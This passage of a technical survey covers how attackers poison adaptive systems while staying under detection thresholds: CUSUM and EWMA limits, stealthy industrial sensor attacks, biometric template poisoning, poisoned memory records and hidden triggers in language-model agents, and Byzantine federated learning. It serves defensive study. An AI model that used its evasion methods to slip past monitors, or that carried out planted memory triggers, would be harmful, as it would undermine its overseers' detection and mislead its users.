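This holds however the attacker arranges the updates, so they can use up h once and then push by an average of k per update for as long as they like. The slow-drift attack described earlier, which moved the baseline 3 standard deviations in 100 updates, needs 590 with this CUSUM in place. That is a large improvement, but the attacker can still move the baseline any distance given enough updates. If the operator measures deviations from a fixed baseline instead, the attacker can hold the estimate only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, or at 52.5 in the example.

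Real drift fits under the allowance in the same way, which is convenient for the operator and equally convenient for the attacker.

The other common test is an exponentially weighted chart, which raises an alarm when a running mean of recent values moves too far from the baseline. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest value and a limit chosen to give the same 465 updates between false alarms, it detects shifts of 0.5 to 3 standard deviations in random data about as quickly as the CUSUM. But that limit is 0.98 standard deviations, so an attacker who controls every value can hold them all just below 0.98 without raising an alarm, which is almost twice what the CUSUM allows.

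### Stealthy attacks on industrial plants

Industrial security researchers have studied this problem closely. The attackers they consider usually falsify sensor readings to mislead a controller rather than poison a model, but the limits on undetected deviation work the same way. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an attacker who knows the detector and always stays below its threshold. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so they compared detectors by the damage an undetected attack could do per unit of time, at a given average time between false alarms.

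Most of the earlier detectors surveyed checked each reading separately, so an attacker could falsify every reading by the full threshold without being detected. A CUSUM detector keeps a running total of how far the readings deviate beyond a set allowance. The attacker can falsify readings by the full threshold only until that total reaches its limit, and after that only by the allowance.

They tried this on a tank in SWaT, the Singapore water plant described earlier. The attacker made the reported water level rise more slowly than the real one, and the tank overflowed if the gap reached 0.3 metres. With separate checks, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Protecting the water's pH was harder. The best of three models increased the time the attacker needed to reach a harmful pH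 of 5 from under three minutes to over five minutes, but couldn't prevent the attack.

More recent attacks are stealthier. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, simulated an attacker who changes the commands to a fluoride pump and subtracts the expected effect from the sensor readings. The trace left in the readings is proportional to the error in the attacker's model of the plant, so a perfect model would leave none. Across 10,201 simulations, the CUSUM gave inconsistent results, while a detector that looks for changes in the pattern of readings over time was more consistent. The attack in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) keeps the detector's score at its normal level while doing harm.

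### A radio monitor that learns to ignore an intruder

Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, studied the dilemma in a system that learns. Radio receivers listen for unauthorised transmitters, and each keeps a running mean of the normal background power. The background drifts, so the receivers have to keep learning. The intruder chooses when and how strongly to transmit but can't tamper with the receivers. All the results come from simulations in which each receiver's model is a single number, so they are best read as an illustration of the mechanisms.

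In the first test, an intruder transmitted continuously for 800 samples. A receiver that learned from every sample stopped raising the alarm after about 150, because its estimate of the normal background had absorbed the intruder's signal. Ardic and Koyuncu then added a gate, a guard that blocks learning while recent measurements look abnormal. The gate kept the alarm on throughout, but the frozen estimate fell behind the drifting background and needed 306 samples to recover after the intruder left.

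Their third version also estimated how fast the background was drifting and kept moving its background estimate at that speed while the gate was closed. It recovered in 50 samples.

The improvement introduced a new weakness. When the intruder raised its power slowly, reaching 1.8 decibels over 1,200 samples, the signal passed the gate in every run, because a running mean with a learning rate of 0.015 trails a rise of that speed by only about 0.1 decibels, a tenth of the gate's threshold. The frozen version absorbed 1.73 decibels. The drift-aware version absorbed 1.84 and then overshot to 2.01, because it treated the attack as a trend and extrapolated it. In some of the other experiments, the genuine background drifted by 3 decibels over 2,600 samples, which is nearly as fast as the attack.

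Short bursts also got past the gate. The intruder could send 100 samples in a window of 400, either together or split up. The gate used a smoothed score with a memory of about 10 samples. At the receivers where the signal was strongest, a continuous burst raised this score to about 1.8, above the threshold of 1. Single-sample bursts raised it to only about 0.45 on average, because the score also included the clean samples between them. A second gate tested each sample separately.

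| Gate | Admitted, one burst of 100 | Admitted, 100 bursts of one | Error absorbed from single-sample bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | 8.6% | 99.6% | 0.27 dB |
| Per-sample | 71.8% | about 62% | about 0.05 dB |
| Both together | fewest of the three | fewest of the three | at most 0.04 dB |

The alarm was on for 95.2% of contaminated samples when they arrived in one long burst, but for only 6.7% when they arrived in single-sample bursts. Requiring samples to pass both gates greatly reduced the damage, although some contaminated samples still got through. The per-sample gate rejected only 1.7% of clean data.

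Attacks that come in bursts are also hard for a CUSUM to detect quickly. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who switch their attacks on and off to delay detection. The CUSUM's running total can fall during each pause, so the evidence takes longer to build up.

### When the drift detector picks the training data

Yang and colleagues tested attacks that must get past both a malware classifier and its accompanying drift detector. Each month, people inspect the 500 programs that the detector ranks as most unusual, which is 8% of the programs in the Windows data and 12% in the Android data. An attack works only if the classifier labels the malware as harmless and the detector does not rank it among those 500.

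They tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compresses each program into a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the average of each class. The version of Transcendent that gave the clearest contrast uses the same kind of compressed data but measures each program's distance from the boundary between the classes. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, builds stand-in models from it, and uses them to find one set of changes that can disguise any malware.

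Against the classifier alone, larger changes worked better. With changes designed on a stand-in classifier, the success rate rose from 78% to 100% on the Windows data and from 72% to 99% on the Android data. With CADE added, the success rate could fall as the changes grew, because heavily altered programs no longer resembled anything in the training set. Large changes got past Transcendent more easily. CADE flags programs that lie far from the average harmless program, but Transcendent doesn't flag them if they are deep on the harmless side of the boundary.

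In the poisoning test, the attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless programs and submitted them with correct labels, hoping that models trained on them would accept any malware carrying the pattern. The operator then retrained both models on the most unusual submissions, because the classifier most needs to learn from unusual programs. This is the opposite of outlier rejection, and it means that the drift detector can select the poisoned programs for training.

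Adding more poisoned programs made the attack more effective against the classifier but sometimes less effective against the detector, CADE. In one Windows test, raising their number from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate against the classifier alone from 87% to 91%, but it also roughly doubled the disguised malware's distance from the average harmless program in CADE's compressed data, from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues think this happened because CADE has to keep the poisoned programs distinguishable from one another, and there was too little space near that average to fit them all. There was no such increase in the same test with a detector that had a larger compressed space.

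The interaction is encouraging for defenders, but it is a side effect of one detector's design, and an attacker who knew about it could use less poison. The tests also made poisoning easier than usual, because every program added for retraining came from the attacker.

### What breaks the tie

If the stream S is equally likely under an attack and a real change, it tells the operator nothing about which one happened. Only some further evidence E can shift the odds. If E is independent of the stream once the true explanation is given, then

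$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S,E)}{P(\text{change}\mid S,E)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{change})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{change})}$$

If an operator considers an attack a tenth as likely as a real change, and then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely under an attack as under a real change, they should put the odds at two to one in favour of an attack. The evidence is useful only if the attacker can't easily fake it.

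Delayed labels are one way to tell an attack from a real change. A spam filter's operator may learn weeks later whether a new kind of message was really harmless, and can then see whether the filter was right to adapt. But the model may do harm in the meantime. Correct labels also don't rule out poisoning, since every poisoned program in the malware study had a correct label.

Independent sensors can help a guard tell an attack from a real change sooner. At a large American water facility, Urbina and colleagues found pairs of signals that almost always moved together. When an attacker controlled only one signal in a pair, a model that used both limited the attacker more than a model of that signal alone. But an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator (a device that carries out commands) can make all the readings agree. For a chatbot, ratings from paid reviewers might serve as the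 second sensor, because someone with a thousand fake accounts can't change them.

Ardic and Koyuncu found that sharing evidence between receivers can help them reject contamination that hits them all together, but can make independent contamination harder to reject. Averaging the evidence from nine receivers makes a signal that reaches all of them equally three times as clear, but makes a signal that reaches only one of them a third as clear. With four receivers, each contaminated half the time, sharing cut the proportion of bad samples admitted to 12% when the contamination hit them all together, less than a third of the figure when each receiver used its own gate. When the contamination hit them independently, sharing raised the proportion from 42% to 50%. The receivers also shared models, and without any defence, a receiver that never received the intruder's signal still picked up errors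 from its neighbours' models.

A known cause is often the most informative evidence that a change is real. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, give the example of a heart trace that changes when someone starts to run. From the trace alone, this can look like a heart problem, but a motion sensor would show that the person is running. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that detectors that used the controller's commands limited attacks about ten times better than detectors that used only past readings.

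The cause should also explain the specific kind of change, because an attacker can time an attack to coincide with a public event. If the chatbot's owner has just released a phone app, a new taste for short answers is plausible among people using the app, but the app doesn't explain the same shift among people on desktop computers.

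## Does outlier rejection work when each person has their own model?

Outlier rejection is much weaker when each person has their own model. It has to estimate what is normal from one person's data, which may be scarce, and whoever is using the account can supply nearly all of that data. But the damage stays within that account.

Legitimate changes in behaviour or appearance are also harder to handle. A person may type quickly at a desk and slowly with one thumb on a bus, or may grow a beard. Such changes mostly average out across thousands of users, but in a model of one person they can look like an attack.

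### A baseline built from ten updates

Suppose a guard estimates a new user's mean and standard deviation from their first ten updates. If the updates are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation s varies around the true value σ as follows:

$$P\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2.70}{9}} \le \frac{s}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{19.02}{9}}\right) = 0.95$$

The numbers 2.70 and 19.02 come from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how the variance of a small normal sample fluctuates. For 95% of users, the estimated standard deviation lies between 0.55 and 1.45 times the true value, so if the true value is 5, the estimate lies between 2.7 and 7.3.

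A threshold of 3 estimated standard deviations can therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4 true ones. The guard rejects 10% of honest updates at the narrow end and about 13 in a million at the wide end. Two people who behave identically can have very different rejection rates because of their first ten updates.

The estimated mean is also off, typically by about 0.3 standard deviations. Averaged over all users, the guard rejects 1.9% of honest updates, seven times the usual 0.27%. Raising the threshold to 4.3 brings the average back to 0.27%, but if a user's standard deviation is estimated at 1.45 times its true value, the guard then accepts some values more than 6 true standard deviations from the mean. Waiting for more data helps, but the typical error in the standard deviation takes about 200 updates to fall to 5%, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) needs more.

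### Should everyone have the same threshold?

Engineers call this shortage of early data the cold start problem, and the usual remedy is to borrow information from other users. A global threshold uses one spread for everyone, and a personal threshold uses each user's own. A third option shrinks the personal estimate towards the population's:

$$s^2_{\text{blend}} = w\,s^2_{\text{personal}} + (1-w)\,s^2_{\text{population}}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+10}$$

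Here n is the number of updates from the user, so ten updates give the two estimates equal weight. The 10 in the formula is an example, and a smaller number suits a population whose members differ a lot. The table shows how many honest updates each guard rejects after ten updates if the population's standard deviation is 5, the threshold is 3 and each person's mean is known.

| Person | True spread | Estimated spread | Global | Personal | Blended |
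|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 5 | 5 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Typical, but the first ten updates were unusually alike | 5 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Erratic | 10 | 10 | 13% | 0.27% | 1.8% |
| Steady | 2 | 2 | almost none | 0.27% | almost none |

A global threshold wrongly rejects updates from people who vary more than average. A personal threshold wrongly rejects updates from people whose first updates were too similar to each other, or whose habits have changed since. The blend of the two still treats erratic people worse than others, but much less so, and their false rejection rate falls to 0.4% after 100 updates. It seems the best default of the three for honest users.

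Blending is less good at stopping attackers. For the steady person, the global guard accepts values up to 7.5 of their own standard deviations out, and the blended guard up to 5.7. Blending also does little to stop an attacker from widening the spread. If the attacker supplies every update and the model keeps updating the spread, the earlier calculation for a moving spread implies that the spread grows without limit once the personal estimate has more than a ninth of the weight, which happens at the second update in this example.

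Fierrez-Aguilar, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2005), in *Adapted User-Dependent Multimodal Biometric Authentication Exploiting General Information*, blended global and personal decision rules in the same way for 75 people identified by fingerprint and signature. The blend worked better than either kind of rule alone. They note that about 4% of people have fingerprints that some sensors can't easily read, and a global rule would tend to reject these people. The test somewhat favoured personal rules, though, because the team deliberately used the poorest-quality finger for a tenth of the users. Poh and Tistarelli, in *Customizing Biometric Authentication Systems via Discriminative Score Calibration*, likewise improved 13 face and speech systems by adding client-specific terms to the score calibration.

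Another way to borrow information is to group similar people. Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, counted how many different machines each of 7,504 employees logged in to per hour. One rule for everyone flagged 1.10% of the observations in a test week. Allowing for the hour and the weekday lowered this to 0.70%. Sorting people into eight groups by behaviour and separating two login methods lowered it to 0.57%. But the data had no attack labels, so some of the alerts that disappeared may have been real attacks. The team also excluded the people with the worst cold start problem, those with fewer than ten observations in the training data.

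Personal thresholds can also change over time. *A study on user-specific threshold configuration for keystroke dynamics* (Pisani, 2024) tested this on systems that recognise people by their typing rhythm. Each system started with 50 samples per person and replaced the oldest whenever it accepted a new one.

| Data | Threshold | Impostor samples accepted | Genuine samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
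| 51 people | fixed | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| 51 people | moving | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| 99 people | fixed | 54.7% | 3.6% |
| 99 people | moving | 41.5% | 6.0% |

The moving threshold kept out more impostors but also rejected genuine users more often, and it affected some users much more than others. One person's threshold became so strict that the system rejected many of their later samples, while another's loosened, so the system rejected fewer of theirs. The impostors were other people typing normally, so the results don't show how well a moving threshold would work against deliberate poisoning.

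### When the attacker supplies every update

Even with a perfect first baseline, most guarantees in robust statistics hold only if the attacker controls a minority of the data. Under Kloft and Laskov's limit, for example, an attacker who controls 90% of the stream can move the centre by up to 9 radii, and one who controls all of it can move the centre any distance.

Someone who borrows a phone for an hour supplies all of its updates for that hour. If the guard takes the median of the last 20 accepted updates, 11 accepted updates from the borrower outnumber the owner's. Keeping all the old data slows the attacker, but a personal model has little of it. If a centroid averages all the data it has accepted and starts with 10 examples, about 17 attack points move it by one radius, compared with about 1,700 if it starts with 1,000 examples.

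### Face templates that update themselves

Biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or habits, are the best-studied case. When someone enrols, the system stores a few samples as their template. At each login it compares the new sample with the template and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Because faces age and lighting changes, many systems add accepted samples to the template, a practice called self-updating.

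A second threshold can decide which samples enter the template. According to *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012), designers make this threshold very conservative to keep impostors out. Windows Hello instead required a PIN or password before an update, while Apple's Face ID updated automatically after a successful login if the image was good enough, according to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019).

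Biggio, Fumera and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012) that a strict update threshold isn't enough to prevent poisoning. They collected 60 photographs of each of 40 people and made each person's template by averaging ten of them. Each person had their own thresholds, and the update threshold was set so that no impostor in the validation data passed. The attacker, who knew the whole system, presented a series of printed faces that gradually changed from the victim's to the attacker's, each just inside the accepted region.

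When the template weighted recent samples more heavily, most attacks replaced it completely within 10 to 20 attempts. After five attempts, the system accepted the attacker's real face 10–20% of the time, up from about 1%, and the victim noticed almost no difference. After ten attempts, the attacker's acceptance rate was close to 50% for most victims, but by then the system often rejected the victims. Starting with five photographs instead of ten halved the number of attempts the attack needed. The strict threshold did not stop an attacker who knew where it was set, and even without an attack it prevented most people's templates from ever updating.

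That experiment assumed a very well-informed attacker. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes a version in which the attacker doesn't know the template and starts from a similar photograph, perhaps from a social network. This attack took more attempts but still worked. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person and to other ways of matching faces.

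### Biometric backdoors

Lovisotto and colleagues tested modern neural networks against a more limited attacker, who has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the camera but can't feed images into the system directly. The attacker wears coloured glasses that make the network process their face as a mixture of their own and the victim's, and changes the glasses at each step so that the mixture moves towards their own face. The aim is for the system to accept the attacker without glasses while still accepting the victim.

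The team simulated this by digitally adding glasses to photographs of 1,000 attacker–victim pairs. Each template started with ten samples and kept every sample accepted after that. The system used the same threshold for all users, and for both logins and updates. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. The table gives the range across three face-recognition networks, and its counts of attempts include rejected ones.

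| How the system compares a new face | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a learned boundary (a one-class support vector machine) | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The closest-sample rule does so badly because it accepts anything within a set distance of any stored sample. One new sample at the edge of the accepted region extends it by a full radius in that direction, but would move the average of ten samples by only an eleventh of a radius. Giving recent samples more weight also made the average easier to poison, raising the attack's success rate with three attempts to 55–86%.

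When the attacker didn't know the network and designed the glasses on a different one, the success rate after ten attempts fell to around 15%. Usually, the attack failed because the system never accepted the glasses. Even this attacker had some help, since the team used the real system to work out which glasses it was likely to accept.

The victims' own rejection rate hardly changed, because their original samples stayed in the template. Kloft and Laskov's defence, which halts learning when false alarms rise, would therefore have had little to detect. It also needs a separate set of trusted samples from the user, which a phone normally doesn't have.

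### Looking for a consistent direction

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, proposed undoing a series of updates if they quickly move the template's centre outside a preset sphere. Lovisotto and colleagues object that honest changes can also move the centre this way. For example, photographs of one person with a moustache form a cluster away from that person's other photographs.

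They instead measured the angle between consecutive updates. If Δᵢ is the line between the template's centre and the i-th new sample, the test computes

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if both samples lie in the same direction and 0 if their directions are at right angles. Poisoned samples all lead towards the attacker's face, so their cosines tend to be high. The team compared the poisoned samples with 1.1 million honest updates, grouped into sequences of photographs that shared an age range, head angle, facial hair or glasses.

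The test caught over 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time. Its equal error rate, where the share of poisoned updates it misses equals the share of honest updates it wrongly flags, was 5.4–7.9% depending on the network, and 11–15% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses. On a phone that updates ten times a day, a false-alarm rate of 7.7% would mean about five false alarms a week. Everyday use might cause fewer, since the test sequences deliberately grouped similar photographs.

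The test needs two samples to compare, but under the closest-sample rule a single poisoned sample was often enough for the attack to succeed. The poison was also not designed to evade the test. An attacker who knew how the test worked could try to vary the direction or let the owner's logins fall between the poisoned ones.

A stronger response to a suspicious change is to ask for proof of identity from outside the data stream. *Your signature is your password* (2020), which studies signatures drawn on phones, proposes another login check and a new training session when the template has changed too much. A thief who has the phone but not the passcode would fail that check.

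Later checks don't help much if the first baseline is already bad. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that needs one poisoned example at enrolment, after which anyone who shows the right visual trigger can log in as that user. An attacker can also target the network that all the templates share. *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of how 51 people used their phones, and the trigger worked 25–48% of the time. The clean models already accepted 16–33% of ordinary impostors, so the trigger added less than its success rate suggests. On one of the four tasks, browsing a photo gallery, it gave almost no advantage.

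### The memories of AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, now raise a similar problem. Many store past requests and their solutions, then retrieve the most similar ones when a new request arrives. A poisoned record can change what the agent does without changing the model's parameters, and the agent may save the bad result as another successful example.

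Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, built a guard called DREAM for these records. It represents each record as a list of numbers, adds a little random noise, and scores how well the record keeps its identity. The score R combines the noisy copy's similarity to the original, how much closer it is to the original than to the average record, and a further measure of how far it has changed. DREAM flags a record if

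$$R < \mu_R - 0.8\,\sigma_R$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. If the scores were normally distributed, this would flag 21% of a perfectly clean memory. DREAM can afford such a strict threshold because it doesn't delete flagged records. It lowers their weight in later searches over repeated rounds, while records that pass the test and have proved useful regain weight. A rarely used honest record has less to protect it, which is the cold start problem again.

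The low threshold also makes masking harder. By the earlier formula, a cluster of identical outliers would have to make up 61% of the records to escape rejection, compared with 10% at a threshold of 3.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on an agent that searches health records and one that answers general questions. In one attack, the planted records responded to a hidden trigger, and in the other, the attacker planted records through ordinary-looking requests. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without a defence and the second is the result with DREAM.

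| Agent and model | How the attacker planted records | Attack success | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-5.4-mini | hidden trigger | 100% → 2.1% | 71% → 85% |
| Health records, Claude Haiku 4.5 | hidden trigger | 62.5% → 3.7% | 46% → 75% |
| Health records, GPT-5.4-mini | ordinary requests | 90.7% → 1.6% | 70% → 77% |
| General questions, GPT-5.4-mini | ordinary requests | 90.8% → 12.0% | 29% → 58% |

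These are large improvements, and on the health records DREAM stayed ahead of the other defences when the number of planted records rose from 4 to 64. Robust statistics help little if the poison doesn't change the quantity they are applied to. One of the other defences was a robust outlier test that removed records whose text was less predictable to a language model than the median by more than one MAD, but the trigger attack on the health records with GPT-5.4-mini still succeeded every time.

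DREAM did less well on general questions. In the last test in the table, a second language model that checked the retrieved records stopped every attack. With a different search method and Claude Haiku 4.5, poisoned records still influenced the agent's reasoning in 75% of cases, about the same as with no defence, although only 1.5% of attacks achieved their final goal. The noise that worked best for general questions was six times as strong as for health records, and weaker noise often failed to protect the agent's reasoning.

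Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the records are malicious, which may not hold if someone takes over the account of an agent with a short history. They also didn't test an attacker who knows the rule. They acknowledge that such an attacker could design records that stay stable under the noise, but argue that this would take more knowledge than attackers in current studies have. That argument is weak for a published method, because an attacker who can run the same software that turns records into numbers could add the noise themselves and keep only the records that score well.

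## Can combining many users' updates protect a shared model?

Combining many users' updates can protect a shared model from a few extreme contributions. It is much weaker against a minority whose updates each look ordinary but all push the same way.

Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which a server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server combines the resulting changes into a new model. The data never leave the devices, so the server can judge each contributor only by the change it sends.

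An attacker in this setting is more powerful than someone who rates a chatbot's answers, because a hacked device can send any update, including one that no real data would produce. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a contributor who may send anything.

### Four rules for combining updates

Suppose n contributors each send one number per model parameter, and f of them are attackers. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values, while the trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest.

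Krum compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then adopts only the update with the lowest total. The idea is that honest updates have many close neighbours, while a harmful one is isolated.

An update can be close to its neighbours overall and still be extreme in one parameter. Bulyan tries to limit the effect of such updates by running Krum repeatedly until it has picked n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the picked values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it.

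The table shows how large a minority of compromised users each rule is designed to tolerate, following *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019).

| Rule | Requirement | Most attackers among 100 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f below n/2 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | f below n/2 | 49 |
| Krum | n at least 2f + 3 | 48 |
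| Bulyan | n at least 4f + 3 | 24 |

All four rules work best when honest updates cluster around one centre, which in practice means contributors hold similar data. For every rule except the median, the operator has to choose f in advance. As with any breakdown point, a group of attackers below that limit can still shift the result somewhat.

### Why honest disagreement gives cover

Honest devices train on different examples, so their updates naturally vary. Malicious updates that stay within that variation are hard to reject without also rejecting honest ones.

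In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) calculated how far attackers can shift the combined update despite such defences. In one example, 24 of 50 contributors are attackers and the server uses the median. The attackers are two short of a majority, so they look for a value that about two honest contributors will exceed by chance. Baruch and colleagues put this value at 1.75 standard deviations above the honest mean. If all the attackers send it, the median will be at or near that value. They can do this without seeing anyone else's updates, by estimating the mean and spread from the data on their own devices.

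Krum can do even worse, because it favours updates with close neighbours and the attackers can all send the same one. Suppose 10 of 51 contributors are attackers, and each sends the honest mean plus one standard deviation in every parameter. If honest noise is independent across many parameters, two honest updates are about as far apart as an honest update and an attacker's. Krum adds up 39 squared distances for each update. These are all about equal for an honest update, but nine of them are zero for an attacker's because the other attackers sent the same update. The attacker's total is therefore about 23% lower, so Krum selects that update.

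Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with attackers making up 20% of the contributors. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. Relative to that figure, it fell by 66% with Krum (to about 20% accuracy), 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a trimmed mean, but by only 28% with a plain average and no defence.

The average did best because it diluted the attack to a fifth of a standard deviation. The version of the trimmed mean in this test keeps the n − 2f values nearest the median. With 10 attackers among 51 contributors, it would typically keep all 10 attackers' values and drop 20 of the 41 honest ones, raising the attackers' share from 20% to about 32%. This result doesn't justify plain averaging, because a single attacker can ruin an average by sending a huge value.

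Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) showed in *Fall of Empires* that robustness guarantees can hold even when an update moves the model in the wrong direction. Most proofs limit the distance between the combined gradient and the true one, but a small error can reverse the direction of a small gradient. In one of their examples, three honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the attackers' values are, but here it still has the wrong sign.

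The danger grows as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains. The theorem in *Fall of Empires* implies that 12 attackers among 25 contributors can reverse the median once the true gradient in every parameter is below 0.29 standard deviations of the honest updates. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 12 attackers (48%) made training with the median fail by sending large reversed gradients. Krum resisted large reversed gradients, but training failed when 11 attackers (44%) sent small ones. Both shares are close to the most that each rule is claimed to tolerate.

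Fang and colleagues used a smaller share of compromised devices, 20 out of 100. The attackers saw only the data and models on their own devices, and designed each update to push the model in the opposite direction to the one it was moving in. The table shows the error rates of neural networks on handwritten digits and on images of tumour tissue.

| Task and rule | No attack | Attackers mislabel their data | Attackers craft their updates |
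|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Tissue, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Tissue, median | 17% | 17% | 57% |

The middle column is closer to what an ordinary user could do, and the damage there is mostly much smaller. But mislabelling is a crude attack, so these results don't show the most damage an attacker could do through data alone.

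### Why the server needs a memory

All of these rules handle each round of training separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this is a weakness of every rule that works this way, however well designed.

Suppose that in every round 99% of contributors send 0 and 1% send 10. If everyone is honest and a rare kind of example produces a gradient of 10, the correct average is 0.1. If the 1% are attackers, the correct average is 0. The two cases look identical within one round, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. An attacker can exploit that error in the same direction every round.

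If the 10s come from rare examples, a different 1% of contributors will send them each round, but if they come from attackers with fixed accounts, the same 1% will. A server that keeps track of contributors can tell the two cases apart over many rounds, but one that starts afresh each round can't.

The theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the contributors' names in each round, and so includes all four rules above. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above the best possible by at least an amount proportional to

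$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here ε is the attacker's share, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its lowest point. More rounds don't reduce this error. A small bias can move the model further when the loss is flatter, before honest gradients counteract it.

### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues add the missing memory in two places. Each contributor sends a running average of its own gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone:

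$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i$$

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last hundred gradients, which cuts the variance of honest contributions by a factor of at least 100 but doesn't shrink a bias that an attacker repeats every round. Perturbations that used to fit within the spread of honest contributions now lie well outside it, unless the attacker makes them much smaller.

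The server then combines the contributions by centred clipping. It starts from v, the combined result of the previous round, and computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

The server counts a contribution in full if it lies within a distance τ of v, and pulls a more distant one back to distance τ from v, so no contributor can move the result by more than τ/n. It then updates the model's parameters by subtracting the learning rate times v. One clipping pass per round is usually enough, and it takes far less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

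If T is the number of rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient during training is then at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\varepsilon\right)}$$

This falls towards zero as T grows, so there is no longer an error floor, but attackers can still slow training down. With 1,000 contributors, the bracket is 0.001 if none are attackers and 0.101 if 10% are. Ignoring constants, training would then need about a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Recruiting more honest contributors would hardly help unless it lowered the attackers' share.

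The proof for centred clipping assumes that attackers make up at most 10% of contributors. The constant in its error bound is 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve, so the proof is better evidence that the error shrinks than of how large it will be. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, of whom 5 were attackers for most attacks and 11 for the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping performed best in almost all cases.

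The result also depends on the same participants being malicious in every round. If the malicious group could change between rounds, the old error floor would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent this.

### When users' data differ

The convergence result assumes that all honest contributors draw their data from the same source, which real users don't do. One person's phone may hold mostly messages in Welsh and another's mostly football scores, so their honest gradients point in different directions round after round. Momentum averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove these lasting differences or an attack that resembles them.

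Some error is unavoidable when honest users' data can differ widely. Suppose the model is a single number, 90% of users have data averaging 0 and the other 10% have data averaging 10. The best shared estimate is 1 if everyone is honest, but 0 if the 10% are attackers imitating such users. The same users send the same updates in both cases, so the server can't tell the cases apart even with a longer record, and its estimate will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

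Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, give an upper limit on this floor. They studied a server that picks a combining rule at random each round from a hidden set, so that attackers can't tailor their updates to one rule. As training goes on, most terms in their bound on the average squared gradient fade away, but one remains:

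$$15\,\bar{\alpha}\,G^2$$

G is a limit on how far any honest user's gradient lies from the overall one, and ᾱ is the average error coefficient of the rules in the set, which depends on the number of attackers. Doubling the differences between users quadruples this term. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

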